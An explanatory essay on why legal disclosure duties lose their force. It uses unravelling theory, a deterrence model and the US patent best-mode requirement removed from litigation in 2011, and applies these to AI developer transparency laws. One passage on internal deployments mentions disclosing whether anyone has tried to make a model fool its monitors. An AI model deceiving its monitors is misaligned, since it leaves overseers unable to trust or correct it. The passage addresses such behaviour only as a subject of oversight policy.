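# Why disclosure duties lose their force and what that means for AI developer transparency rules

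## What makes a disclosure duty work

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell a regulator, a counterparty or the public something one knows. Inventors owe them to the patent office, drug companies to trial registries, chemical manufacturers to environmental agencies and listed companies to their shareholders. Legislators tend to choose disclosure when one party has facts that others need and requiring it to share them seems cheaper or less intrusive than telling it how to run its business.

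Some disclosure duties are hollowed-out, meaning that they remain law but breaking them has little or no consequence. The clearest example is in US patent law, which requires an applicant to describe the best way the inventor knows to carry out the invention (the "best mode"). In 2011 Congress kept this requirement but removed the penalty that had enforced it. Hardly anyone can enforce the duty now, though patent lawyers still advise their clients about it.

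Newer disclosure laws could also lose their force. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Outsiders cannot see much of what these companies must report. Whether the companies report it will depend on more than the wording of the laws.

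### The seven parts of a duty

A disclosure rule might require a ferry company to tell the harbour authority within a day whenever an engine failure leaves one of its ships adrift for more than ten minutes. Even this simple rule has seven parts, each of which can fail on its own.

| Part | In the ferry rule | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The ferry company | A subsidiary outside the rule operates the ships |
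| Trigger | Ten minutes adrift | The rule covers only "serious" failures, and the company decides what is serious |
| Content | Time, place and cause | The form has no space for the cause |
| Recipient | The harbour authority | Nobody there reads the reports |
| Checker | An official who compares the reports with radar logs | The official has no access to the logs |
| Enforcer | The authority's lawyers | Only a distant ministry may sue, and it has other priorities |
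| Penalty | A fine of up to $1 million | No court ever imposes it |

The checker's job is verification, meaning any way for someone other than the discloser to establish that a disclosure is true and complete. Completeness is usually harder to establish than truth, because an official can examine a false report but not one the company never sent. The radar log matters because it exists whether or not the company reports.

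Anyone can find the first four parts in the text of a rule. The other three depend heavily on budgets, staffing and the habits of courts, so a duty can lose its force even if its text stays the same.

### Why a company might speak unprompted

Forcing companies to disclose what they know would matter much less if they volunteered it. In 1981, two economists published arguments that companies will do this under certain conditions, through a mechanism economists call unravelling.

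*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it but may not lie about it, and buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

If buyers start by assuming an unlabelled box holds 50, the average, any seller with more than 50 gains by labelling the box. Only boxes with 50 or fewer stay unlabelled, so buyers lower their estimate to 25, and now sellers with 26 to 50 want labels too. The estimate keeps dropping until buyers assume any unlabelled box is empty. Buyers can likewise infer that a vague label such as "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven.

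This is fairly obvious in a competitive market. Grossman's more surprising result is that it also holds for a monopolist, who has no honest rival to fear. A seller of quality *i* can always disclose it exactly and collect *p*ᵢ, the price buyers would pay if they knew the quality, so a vaguer statement is worth making only if it brings in at least as much. If sellers of several different qualities all made the same vague statement, buyers would offer a price somewhere between what the best and worst products are worth. The best seller could get more by disclosing and would do so, then the next best, until the worst had no better sellers left to be grouped with.

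Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game. An interested party, such as a salesman facing a customer or a regulated firm facing a regulator, has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The regulator's best policy is to assume that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable, and the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

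Both proofs depend on conditions. Milgrom's version of full disclosure requires that communication cost nothing and that the decision-maker can detect any withholding. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows the number, and they can verify it at no cost. Grossman also ruled out lying, to find out what a disclosure law adds to a law against fraud. So even the theory of voluntary disclosure assumes much of what the table above lists, namely that someone can check what sellers say and that sellers have some reason not to lie.

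### Why silence often survives

The chain breaks if buyers aren't certain that the seller has counted the apples. Silence may then mean either a bad box or an uncounted one, so a seller who knows the box is bad can pass for one who never looked. AI developers are sometimes in this position. One company may test its model for a dangerous capability (something the model can do that could contribute to mass harm, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks unaided) and find it, while another never runs the test. If neither publishes anything, outsiders can't tell the two apart. A company that expects to benefit from this confusion also has a reason not to test.

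Unravelling also requires people to be suspicious of silence, and they are less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld varied with how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on the results of their choices.

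The apple example shows how much such leniency lets sellers hide. If buyers treat an unlabelled box as holding 20 apples, every seller with fewer than 20 does best to say nothing, and the process stops there. If all numbers are equally likely, buyers of unlabelled boxes then pay for 20 apples and get about ten on average, even though no seller has lied.

A larger experiment found similar problems when the quality of AI products was hidden. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a simulated market in which participants worked through three kinds of task over ten rounds. In each round, they could delegate the decision to an AI system chosen from a pool that included some poor-quality systems. The experimenters varied the share of poor systems (low, medium or high) and whether participants saw a system's accuracy score or no information about its quality. An additional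 group faced the high share of poor systems and saw scores for both accuracy and data quality.

Participants who saw no information about the systems used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only a little from experience. Seeing the accuracy score alone helped participants avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems in the market. Participants with full information delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. Because the experimenters decided what each group saw, the result applies only to how recipients use information, not to whether sellers disclose it. It does suggest that recipients can fail to make full use of even a complete disclosure.

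Evidence from real markets supports this. Reviewing earlier research, Erlei and colleagues report that when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier products used them and makers of less healthy ones often did not. Mandatory labels changed what people bought.

Among AI companies, unravelling seems to have stalled. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale for how much they publish about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. That drop overstates the change because the researchers had rewritten the criteria and added new companies, but some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

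IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney stayed at 14 and five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) landed in the middle. On the unravelling argument, IBM's openness should have made the other companies' silence look bad and pushed them to disclose more. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little reason to stand out at the top. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so buyers can't use that omission to tell the companies apart.

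### The deterrence inequality

Where silence pays, a law has to make it cost more than it brings in. The standard economic account of deterrence puts this in one line. A firm complies when

*p* × *F* + *R* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach, *F* is the penalty, *R* is the reputational loss the firm expects from staying silent, and *G* is what it gains by staying silent.

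In the ferry example, suppose reporting an engine failure would cost the company $200,000 in inspections and cancelled sailings (*G*). The fine for not reporting is $1 million, and the harbour authority discovers one unreported failure in four. Discovery would also cost the company $200,000 in lost bookings. The expected cost of silence is therefore $300,000, made up of $250,000 in fines and $50,000 in lost bookings, so the company reports. Small changes in enforcement can make silence cheaper than reporting.

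| Enforcement | Expected fine | Expected loss of reputation | Cost of silence | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority finds one breach in four and always fines | $250,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Authority finds one breach in ten and always fines | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | No |
| Authority finds one in four and fines one in ten of those | $25,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 | No |
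| Authority finds one in four and never fines | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | No |
| As above, but the legislature raises the fine to $10 million | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | No |

*F* should be the penalty a firm can expect once its breach is detected, which may be far below the figure in the statute. If no one ever imposes the penalty, *F* is zero, and raising the statutory figure tenfold doesn't change that. Better detection helps little either. If the authority found half of all breaches but never fined anyone, silence would save the company $200,000 and cost it only $100,000 in lost bookings.

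The inequality is a simplification. Some managers obey the law because it is the law, and many would not know how to estimate *p*. Firms may also fear a fine for years before they notice that it never comes, so compliance can outlast enforcement. The damage to a firm's reputation from not disclosing also depends on what its rivals do. A company loses little by keeping quiet if its rivals are quiet too, which fits the way the large AI developers bunch in the middle of the transparency index.

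### What AI developers know and others do not

For frontier developers, both *G* and *p* depend on how much the company knows that nobody else does. Some of this knowledge comes from test results. Developers run extensive evaluations of what their models can do and base release decisions partly on the results. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often published too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce those results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, also reports that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

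Unreleased models are even harder for outsiders to observe. Developers use their strongest systems internally to write code and help build the next model, sometimes long before the public hears of them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. The paper also lists what developers could disclose about such use, including how long a model runs without a human steering it, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. Outsiders are unlikely to learn any of this unless the company tells them.

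Companies have reasons, some of them good, to keep details of internal use private. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these details could tip off competitors about a new training run or help an attacker get around safeguards. Admitting that models work with little oversight could also prompt regulators to step in. All of these risks add to *G*. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. This would reduce what a company loses by disclosing, but regulators could still object to what they learn.

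Detection is the weaker side. When a model is released publicly, users complain about it, and independent researchers, journalists and rivals look for its faults. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such signals. Regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do, and they cannot tell whether staff follow the company's stated safety rules. If a model misbehaves on its developer's own servers and harms no one outside, the developer's employees may be the only people able to report it.

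## The best mode requirement before 2011

Inventors, like AI developers, know things about their work that outsiders cannot easily find out. Until 2011, an inventor who kept the best mode secret could lose the patent.

### The patent bargain

Lawyers often describe a patent as a bargain. As the Supreme Court (2023) summarised it in *Amgen v. Sanofi*, the inventor puts a new technology into the public domain by disclosing it and in exchange gets a limited period of protection from competitors. The protection now lasts 20 years.

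An inventor can get more than the patent bargain is meant to give by patenting the second-best version of a product and keeping the best one secret. Competitors then can't use the patented invention for 20 years, and they are still behind when the patent expires.

Congress tried from the start to stop inventors from withholding information in their patents, according to the history in *Best Mode* (Walmsley, 2002). Under the Patent Act of 1790, a company accused of infringement could defend itself by showing that the patent did not contain the "whole of the truth" about the invention. The 1836 Act required the inventor of a machine to explain the "several modes" of applying its principle, and in 1870 Congress changed this to the "best mode". Walmsley criticises the Supreme Court for ignoring the word "best" when it discussed disclosure in two cases over the next ten years.

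### Three requirements and a two-step test

Section 112 of the patent statute governs the specification, the part of a patent that explains the invention. (Separate numbered claims define what the patent covers.) It sets three requirements:

- **Written description:** the specification must show that the inventor really had the claimed invention. The test, as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Ariad Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Eli Lilly & Co*, is whether it "reasonably conveys" this to skilled readers.
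- **Enablement:** it must teach people skilled in the field to make and use the invention without undue experimentation.
- **Best mode:** it must set out the best way of carrying out the invention that the inventor has thought of.

Enablement depends on what a skilled reader would understand, which other experts can testify about, while best mode depends on what the inventor believed. *Chemcast Corporation v. Arco Industries Corporation* (1990), decided by the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, set out a two-step test for best mode. In the first step, which is wholly subjective, a court determines whether the inventor, when filing, knew of a way of carrying out the claimed invention that he or she considered better than any other. If so, the court takes the second step, which is largely objective. It compares what the inventor knew with what the specification discloses,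 and decides whether a skilled reader could carry out the preferred version from the specification.

The invention in that case was a grommet, a plug for sealing holes in sheet metal, with a soft base and a harder locking part. Its inventor, Phillip Rubright, had considered only one material for the locking part, a PVC compound that a supplier had spent 750 hours developing for his company, Chemcast. The patent named neither the supplier nor the compound, and it suggested a hardness far below that of the material he used. Chemcast argued that at least eight other suppliers could have made something suitable, but it lost its claim. The judges said this argument confused enablement with best mode. Others might be able to make a working grommet, but they could not make the one Rubright preferred and "would not even have known where to look".

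An example shows how the three requirements differ. Suppose a chemist discovers a reaction that makes a painkiller and claims it at any temperature from 60 to 120°C. Over most of that range, about 40% of the raw material turns into the drug. Her notebook records that 90% does at 84°C, but she leaves this out of the application.

She has met the written description requirement, because the text shows that she had invented the reaction. She has also met the enablement requirement, because any competent chemist can follow her instructions and get the drug. But she has not disclosed her best mode, because the notebook proves that she preferred 84°C when she filed, and a reader who sees only the range cannot tell that one temperature is special. After the patent expires, a competitor who follows the instructions as written could need more than twice as much raw material per dose.

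She would probably still have to disclose the right temperature even if a competitor could find it by trial and error. In *Bayer AG v. Schein Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2002), the Federal Circuit explained that only inventors know which version they prefer, so they have to disclose it even if skilled people could have carried it out without help.

With small changes to the facts, she would not have violated the best mode requirement, under rules given in the USPTO's *The Best Mode Requirement* (2017), a chapter of the patent office's manual for examiners, and in Chisum's *Best Mode Concealment and Inequitable Conduct in Patent Procurement* (1997).

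| Change to the facts | Has she broken the duty? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She discovers the 84°C peak a week after filing | No | Only what she knew on the filing date counts |
| She wrongly believes that 100°C is best, and discloses that | No | Her belief counts, even if it is mistaken |
| She lists 84°C among 30 temperatures without marking it | No | She need not say which version is best |
| Her employer's factory staff know about 84°C but she does not | No | The inventor's knowledge counts, not the company's |
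| She leaves out 84°C by oversight | Unclear | Courts disagreed about whether concealment had to be intentional |

Some of these rules were easy to exploit. *Is Best Mode the Worst?* (Markham, 2011) gives the example of an application that lists several hundred similar compounds, one of them much more effective than the rest. The inventor has complied, but others could need months or years to find that compound. A company could also benefit from not telling its inventor about the best mode. In *Glaxo v. Novopharm* (1995), the Federal Circuit found no violation because nobody had proved that the inventor himself knew of the best mode. Chisum notes that, on the majority's reasoning, the result would have been the same if the company had deliberately kept the information from him.

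### Who could catch a withheld best mode

The USPTO examines every application before it grants a patent, but its examiners could hardly ever check whether the applicant had disclosed the best mode. They see what the applicant has written and what others have published, but not laboratory notebooks. Under the USPTO's manual, they must assume that an application discloses the best mode unless they have evidence to the contrary. The USPTO calls a proper rejection on this ground "extremely rare" and concedes that examiners rarely have access to the information they would need for one.

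That left enforcement to the companies that patent owners sued. A defendant could argue that the patent was invalid because the inventor had withheld the best mode, and it could use discovery to look for evidence. In US courts, discovery lets each side demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. In the chemist's case, a generic drug maker would have asked for the notebook. Sometimes the inventor's own testimony was enough. In one case that the Federal Circuit reviewed in *Bayer*, the inventor of a bone implant testified that the patent left out details that had proved "quite important" to making the implant.

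Violating the requirement made the affected claims invalid, however badly the accused infringer had behaved. Chisum calls this "the death sentence for a patent". If the applicant had deliberately concealed the best mode, a court could refuse to enforce the whole patent and sometimes related patents.

In effect, the government left checking and enforcement to the inventor's competitors, who had a strong financial interest in doing this work and paid for it themselves. But they did it only when a patent owner sued them. If a patent was never litigated, a best mode the inventor had withheld was likely to stay hidden.

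### How often anyone enforced it

Markham, a law student and former patent examiner, searched the legal database LEXIS for decisions on the best mode requirement to try to measure how much difference the requirement made.

| Where and when | Cases on best mode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Patent office appeal board, 1981–2009 | 6 | The board reversed the examiner's rejection in 5 and did not reach the issue in 1 |
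| Federal district courts, 2005–2009 | 50 of 7,891 patent cases | The challenge failed in 37, succeeded in 9 and survived a motion to end it in 4 |
| Federal Circuit, 2002–2009 | 13 | The court upheld a finding of violation in 1, reversed one in 5, upheld a finding of no violation in 5 and made other rulings in 2 |

In 29 years of published decisions, the appeal board never upheld an examiner's rejection of claims for failing to disclose the best mode. These decisions leave out rejections that applicants did not appeal, which the patent office did not count. Still, they are consistent with the office's own manual.

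The 0.6% figure understates how often best mode came up when it could have, because the 7,891 cases include many in which nobody disputed the patent's validity. Published decisions also miss cases that the parties settled, perhaps because of a damaging notebook. Markham cites an earlier study by Allison and Lemley of final rulings on validity from 1989 to 1996, in which best mode challenges succeeded in 16 of 45 cases, or about 36%. This was almost the same as the rates for enablement and obviousness. Markham found a success rate of 18%, half as high, but the two studies did not count the same kinds of ruling.

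In six cases from 2002 to 2009, the Federal Circuit ruled directly on a district court's finding of a best mode violation. It reversed five of those findings. In *Bayer*, the court counted only seven occasions on which it or its predecessor courts had held claims invalid for violating the best mode requirement. Markham found one more that the court had missed.

Low numbers like these could mean that inventors were getting away with concealment or, as Markham acknowledges, that most complied. The data cannot distinguish between the two. The penalty was large enough to matter even if it was unlikely to be imposed. For the owner of a patent worth $1 billion, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected cost of $10 million, which may well be more than a secret temperature is worth. The risk was still real in 2011, when the Federal Circuit affirmed a judgment against the company Wellman because its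 patents did not disclose the best mode (Bloomberg, 2011).

### The dispute over abolishing it

Large patent owners, including Eli Lilly, General Electric and 3M, wanted the requirement abolished, and most academics and official panels that took a position wanted it abolished or changed. Generic drug makers led the effort to keep it. They use brand-name patents to develop their own products, and they could use the best mode defence to end those patents early.

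The critics mainly objected that so much depended on one person's state of mind on one day, usually many years before the lawsuit. Chisum considered the date arbitrary, since many inventions develop gradually. It was also unclear how much an inventor had to disclose. By Walmsley's count, the Federal Circuit had used seven standards by 2002, so inventors had to disclose more than they needed to or risk their patents. Judge Rader, concurring in the Federal Circuit's *Bayer AG v. Schein Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, warned that a broad version of the rule would become "a minefield for wary and unwary alike".

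Critics also blamed the requirement for the cost of patent suits. In 2009, the median cost was $5.5 million for suits with more than $25 million at stake. According to Chisum, defendants with weak technical arguments turned to best mode as a last resort, partly because it let them attack the inventor's character instead of the technology. A best mode defence could also give them access to trade secrets. When Phillip M. Adams & Associates sued Dell, Dell raised the defence and the court ordered Adams to hand over its secret source code.

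But nobody had shown how much of the cost was due to best mode. In 1992 an official commission recommended abolishing the requirement, partly to save money, but Markham found no evidence in its report that abolition would do so. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, made a similar case in 2004, though its own study suggested that lawyers saw other issues as the main causes of expense. Defenders of the requirement argued that routine discovery would turn up most of the same documents anyway.

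Foreign applicants had a more specific complaint. An inventor who files at home and later in the United States can usually claim the earlier date, but at that time only if the home application met the US best mode rule. A French or Japanese company therefore had to follow an American rule when writing an application for its own patent office. One French company lost its claims in this way. Its patents, on a device for feeding rivets to assembly machines, went back to a French application of 1988 (Federal Circuit, 2013). Finnegan's *Best Mode Violation Requires Intentional Concealment* (2013) reports that a US district court held the claims invalid in September 2011 for failing to disclose the best mode, and that the company did not get the ruling reversed until May 2013.

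Other countries also had a best mode requirement, contrary to a related argument by its critics. Markham cites a 2005 survey that found the requirement in 24 countries, including the United States, Canada, Australia, India and Brazil. The critics had a stronger argument when they compared the United States with the major patent systems of Europe and Japan.

Finally, critics considered the requirement redundant because enablement already made inventors teach the public enough. The chemist's application is a counterexample, since it enables readers to make the drug but omits what they would most want to know. Chisum makes the redundancy argument better, pointing out that inventors already have a reason to disclose a valuable version of their invention, because someone else might patent it if they leave it out.

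That risk is smaller if the inventor is the first to patent the withheld version. Petherbridge and Rantanen point out in *In Memoriam Best Mode* that an inventor who withholds the best version may be able to patent it later as an improvement. The chemist could wait a few years, apply for a patent on the reaction at 84°C and cite the much higher yield as evidence that it is a separate invention. Had she disclosed the temperature at the start without claiming it, it would have entered the public domain at once, and obvious variations on it would have become unpatentable too. They argue from generic examples, so they do not establish how often this happened. Their argument is still the strongest reply to the claim that enablement was enough, because it identifies a loss to the public that enablement does not prevent.

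### Anvik v. Nikon

One late case had several of these problems. In September 2005 Anvik Corporation sued Nikon over three patents on photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on products such as flat-panel displays. Several display makers later became defendants too. Anvik's founder, Kanti Jain, had invented a way of scanning a panel in overlapping hexagons so that every part received the same exposure. The patent drawings show the source of the hexagonal beam as little more than a box.

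Jain had designed such a light source, a hexagonal tunnel lined with mirrors, and had drawn it in the same notebook as the scanning system. He had described it in a separate patent application, which the first scanning patent did not mention. Nikon argued that he had "intentionally gamed the system", according to *The Inventor's Burden*, an account of the case by the law firm Sunstein. If the separate application failed, he could still keep the light source secret, because the patent office did not publish pending applications at the time.

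Nearly 20 years after filing, Jain testified that the tunnel was "most likely" the best design he had thought of until then. But he denied that it was his preferred light source for the scanning system. He said he had known of other methods but could not recall them. The judge did not believe him and ruled all three patents invalid without a trial. Nikon dates the decision to March 30, 2012, just over five weeks before a jury was due to hear the case. *Patent Mistake Kills $1.8B Suit Against Nikon* (Gold, 2012) put the potential damages at $1.8 billion.

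When the Federal Circuit decided *Anvik Corporation v. Nikon Precision, Inc* (2013), Congress had already abolished the penalty, but only for suits filed after the change, so the judges applied the old rule. They reversed the lower court's decision and sent the case back, because Nikon needed clear and convincing evidence and whether to believe Jain was normally a question for a trial. A jury might accept that he had forgotten the alternatives after two decades, especially since an expert had testified that comparable light sources were well known when he filed his patent application. More than seven years after Anvik sued, no court had settled what Jain preferred when he applied, and he had still not named another light source that he considered suitable.

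## How the 2011 patent reform kept the duty and removed the penalty

President Obama signed the America Invents Act on September 16, 2011, about six months before the trial judge ruled against Anvik. It was the biggest change to US patent law in nearly sixty years, but the part on best mode, Section 15, is only a few sentences long. That section stopped courts and the patent office from striking down a patent because the inventor had withheld the best mode, but inventors still had to disclose it.

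### What section 15 changed

| Provision | Before | Since September 16, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 112, on what an application must contain | The applicant must disclose the best mode | The same |
| Section 282, on defences in patent suits | A defendant could attack a claim for breach of any requirement in section 112 | Any requirement except best mode |
| Sections 119(e) and 120, on priority from earlier US filings | The earlier filing had to disclose the best mode | It need not |

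The reform removed the penalty mainly by changing section 282. Under the current text of *35 U.S.C. § 282. Presumption of validity; defenses*, a claim can no longer be "canceled or held invalid or otherwise unenforceable" for failure to disclose the best mode. The word "invalid" rules out the defence that Nikon used. "Canceled" covers post-grant review, a procedure created by the same act that lets competitors ask the patent office to withdraw a recently granted patent. "Unenforceable" covers the accusation that the applicant deceived the office.

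The changes to sections 119(e) and 120 matter because inventors often file more than once. The chemist might file a provisional application in January, to secure a date, and a full one in December. If a rival publishes the same reaction in June, her patent depends on the January date. Under the old law she could rely on that date only if the January filing disclosed the 84°C peak, but now she can rely on it even if the filing left the peak out.

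Congress applied section 15 to every proceeding that began on or after the day of signing, whatever the age of the patent. Inventors who had hidden a best mode while the penalty was in force could therefore no longer be penalised for it in new suits. Defendants in existing suits, such as Nikon, could still raise the concealment as a defence.

### Why Congress stopped short of repeal

A House bill of 2005 would have abolished the best mode requirement, but it died in committee. The compromise that Congress eventually passed originated with Mike Pence, then a representative from Indiana. In 2007 Pence first backed full repeal in the House Judiciary Committee, then offered an amendment that kept best mode as a condition for getting a patent but removed it from litigation. In a floor speech that September, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Patent Reform Act of 2007* (2007), he said the amendment was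 meant "to maintain in the law the idea" that applicants should disclose extensively. He also called the requirement "archaic and costly" and proposed a further amendment to keep it out of post-grant review.

The House passed that bill, but the Senate never voted on it. According to *Patent Reform and Best Mode* (Vacca, 2012), a Senate bill adopted the compromise in 2009, while that year's House bill left the litigation defence unchanged. Both chambers agreed on the compromise in 2011.

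The committee discussed the final bill only briefly in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 112-98* (2011). It called disclosure part of the "important tradeoff that underlies the patent laws", then listed the critics' objections, including the mistaken claim that only US law had the requirement. It concluded that the defences should be removed, but did not explain how a duty that nobody could enforce in court would preserve the tradeoff.

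Robert Armitage, a former patent counsel of Eli Lilly and one of the act's main drafters, later said that Congress kept the requirement "at least nominally" but made it meaningless because simple repeal was not "within the realm of the politically possible". His account fits the lobbying, since the compromise gave the companies that wanted repeal nearly everything they had asked for.

Some academics found this hard to take seriously. Chiang (2011), in *Guest Post on Best Mode by Tun-Jen Chiang*, compared Congress to a parent who gives a child matches and forbids him to play with them, then promises that nobody will watch or punish him. Vacca considers a more charitable reading, in which Congress may have been telling the patent office to start enforcing best mode itself. But four days after the signing, the office told its examiners that their practice on best mode would not change.

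### Objections before the patent issues

The USPTO interprets section 282 as protecting patents but not applications, so an examiner can still reject a claim for failure to disclose the best mode. In theory this is a serious threat, because examiners must refuse amendments that introduce new matter. An applicant who left the best mode out of the original filing would have to file again and accept a later filing date, and a competitor might have published before then.

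Examiners still assume that every application complies, and Congress gave them no new way to check. In June 2011 Pence wrote approvingly in the Congressional Record that once the examiner is satisfied, "the issue is settled forever". Because examiners assume compliance, the issue is usually settled on the day of filing.

Competitors have a better reason to look, but almost no way to intervene. In *The "New Kawai"*, Wegner (2016) reviewed the available procedures and found only one that might still be open to them. Competitors can send an examiner publications that bear on a pending application, but these are unlikely to reveal an inventor's private preference. They can also ask the patent office to review a patent it has granted, but one type of review considers only earlier patents and publications, and the other excludes best mode.

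The remaining option is a protest, a written objection to a pending application. The patent office accepts failure to disclose the best mode as a ground for a protest, but it must receive the protest before it publishes the application, unless the applicant consents. The competitor would therefore have to know about the application while it was still secret and know which version of the invention its inventor preferred. A former employee might know both, but few other people would. After filing, the protester has no further part in the process, and the applicant need not reply unless the office asks.

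### Accusations of deceit

Everyone involved in an application owes the patent office a duty of candour, which means telling it anything they know that is material to whether the invention deserves a patent. David Hricik, who lectures patent lawyers on ethics, wrote on the blog Patently-O (2015) that the office considers leaving out the best mode to be withholding material information, because an applicant needs to disclose it to get a patent.

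Courts used to enforce this duty mainly through the doctrine of inequitable conduct, under which deceiving the patent office could make a whole patent unenforceable. In May 2011 the Federal Circuit made inequitable conduct much harder to prove in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson*. An accused infringer must now separately prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the office and that the office would not have granted the claim had it known the truth. The court waived the second requirement for egregious misconduct, such as filing a plainly false affidavit.

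*Therasense* alone might not have ruled out best mode cases. An examiner who knew that the chemist had left out 84°C would have had to reject her claim, so the omission was material, and her notebook might help to prove that she intended to deceive. The bigger obstacle is the phrase "otherwise unenforceable" in section 282.

Vacca thinks a defendant probably could not get around section 15 by arguing that the patent is unenforceable because of the deceit and not the missing best mode, because the section draws no such distinction and Congress knew that defendants often presented best mode violations as inequitable conduct. The House committee's report supports his view. It describes intentional concealment of the best mode as a basis for the unenforceability defence and states that the act removes that basis.

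Hricik suggests a smaller use for the omission, as evidence of intent in a case about something else. If the chemist had also hidden an article, published before she filed, that described her reaction, her silence about 84°C might help persuade a judge that she meant to deceive. But Congress weakened this route too, because the act lets a patent owner bring omitted information to the office after the patent issues, in a procedure called supplemental examination. If the patent survives, defendants generally can't use that information to accuse the owner of inequitable conduct.

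### Discipline and prosecution

The patent office also licenses the lawyers and agents who file applications, and it can discipline them for dishonesty. A lawyer who knowingly helps a client hide the best mode breaks its rules. The risk of discipline may worry a careful lawyer more than the client, who has no licence to lose. But the office would first have to learn what the lawyer knew, and conversations between lawyers and clients are usually confidential.

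Vacca suggests that examiners could make both discipline and criminal prosecution more credible by asking every applicant whether the inventor had a best mode and, if so, where the application describes it. Examiners can already demand any information they reasonably need, and the Federal Circuit has read this power broadly. In *Star Fruits v. United States*, the patent office asked a plant breeder about sales of its variety anywhere in the world. The breeder refused, the office treated the application as abandoned, and the court upheld the demand.

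The question would make concealment riskier because the chemist could no longer stay silent. She would have to identify the 84°C peak or lie to a federal agency, which is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Her lawyer would have to ask her about it too.

Vacca rejects the proposal. The main difficulty is detecting the lie. Before 2011, evidence of concealment came out in lawsuits because defendants had a reason to look for it. When Congress removed the penalty, it also removed the main reason anyone had to detect a breach. The rivet-machine case shows how quickly evidence could come out under the old rules. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the defendant questioned the two French inventors under oath on July 29 and August 2, 2011, and added a best mode defence on August 8. In a suit filed after the reform, that defence would fail, and a patent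 owner could probably persuade the judge to block questions about it.

Time limits also make punishment less likely. Prosecutors must bring charges within five years of the false statement, even if nobody could have discovered it in that time. The patent office must begin disciplinary proceedings within ten years of the misconduct or one year of learning about it, whichever comes first. In the Anvik case, both deadlines would have passed long before Kanti Jain testified about his light source.

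Vacca also objects that lawyers could protect themselves by making sure they never learned what the inventor preferred, and that the threat of prosecution might discourage honest inventors from applying. The second objection is speculative, since inventors already face the same false-statement law when they sign other papers for the patent office. The detection problem alone is enough to defeat the proposal.

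Congress had options between full enforcement and none. Vacca mentions keeping the inequitable conduct defence while dropping invalidity, or letting the patent office cancel claims for best mode violations. Either would have left competitors a reason to look for withheld information.

### What the chemist risks now

Suppose the chemist files today and leaves out 84°C. Her patent is worth $200 million, and keeping the temperature secret is worth another $3 million. Under the old law, she might have estimated a 2% chance that a rival would expose her in court and win. Silence would then have had an expected cost of $4 million, more than the secret was worth, so she would have disclosed the temperature.

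Today she could lose the claim for this reason only if an examiner rejected it. If the chance that an examiner learns about her notebook is one in 100,000, her expected loss from staying silent is $2,000. At those odds, the fear of rejection alone would make her disclose only if her patent were worth more than $300 billion.

A generic drug maker might still obtain the notebook to argue that her reaction was obvious, but it could not use the entry about 84°C to invalidate her patent for failure to disclose the best mode.

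She does have some commercial reasons to disclose. A rival who discovers the peak independently might patent it. The 2011 act strengthened the defence for companies that were already using an invention when someone else patented it, but disclosing the temperature could stop the rival from getting the patent at all. Disclosure could also help her if a court decides that her claim to the whole range from 60 to 120°C is too broad. She may still be able to defend a narrower claim around 84°C, but only if her application describes it.

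These reasons are strongest when others are likely to find the peak anyway. They hardly matter when she is confident that nobody else will, which is also when the public has the most to lose from her silence.

Some applicants seem to have noticed that the penalty is gone. In 2015 Hricik wrote that he had "repeatedly" heard of clients asking their lawyers to leave out the best mode, especially in biology and chemistry. A lawyer who objects has to admit to the client that the omission will not invalidate the patent. Hricik's account is second-hand and gives no numbers, so it cannot show whether patents as a whole disclose less than they did before 2011. That would be hard to measure because it requires comparing patents with what their inventors privately knew, which lawsuits now rarely reveal.

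### What the public may lose

Petherbridge and Rantanen argue that the public loses more than the few methods inventors keep secret. When an inventor discloses the best mode, skilled readers can predict more of what comes next, so the next inventor has to go further to produce something that isn't obvious. This leaves more free public knowledge between one patent and the next. Detailed disclosure can also narrow what a patent covers, because courts sometimes treat the details of an especially effective version as essential to the invention. A competitor who avoids those details then does not infringe.

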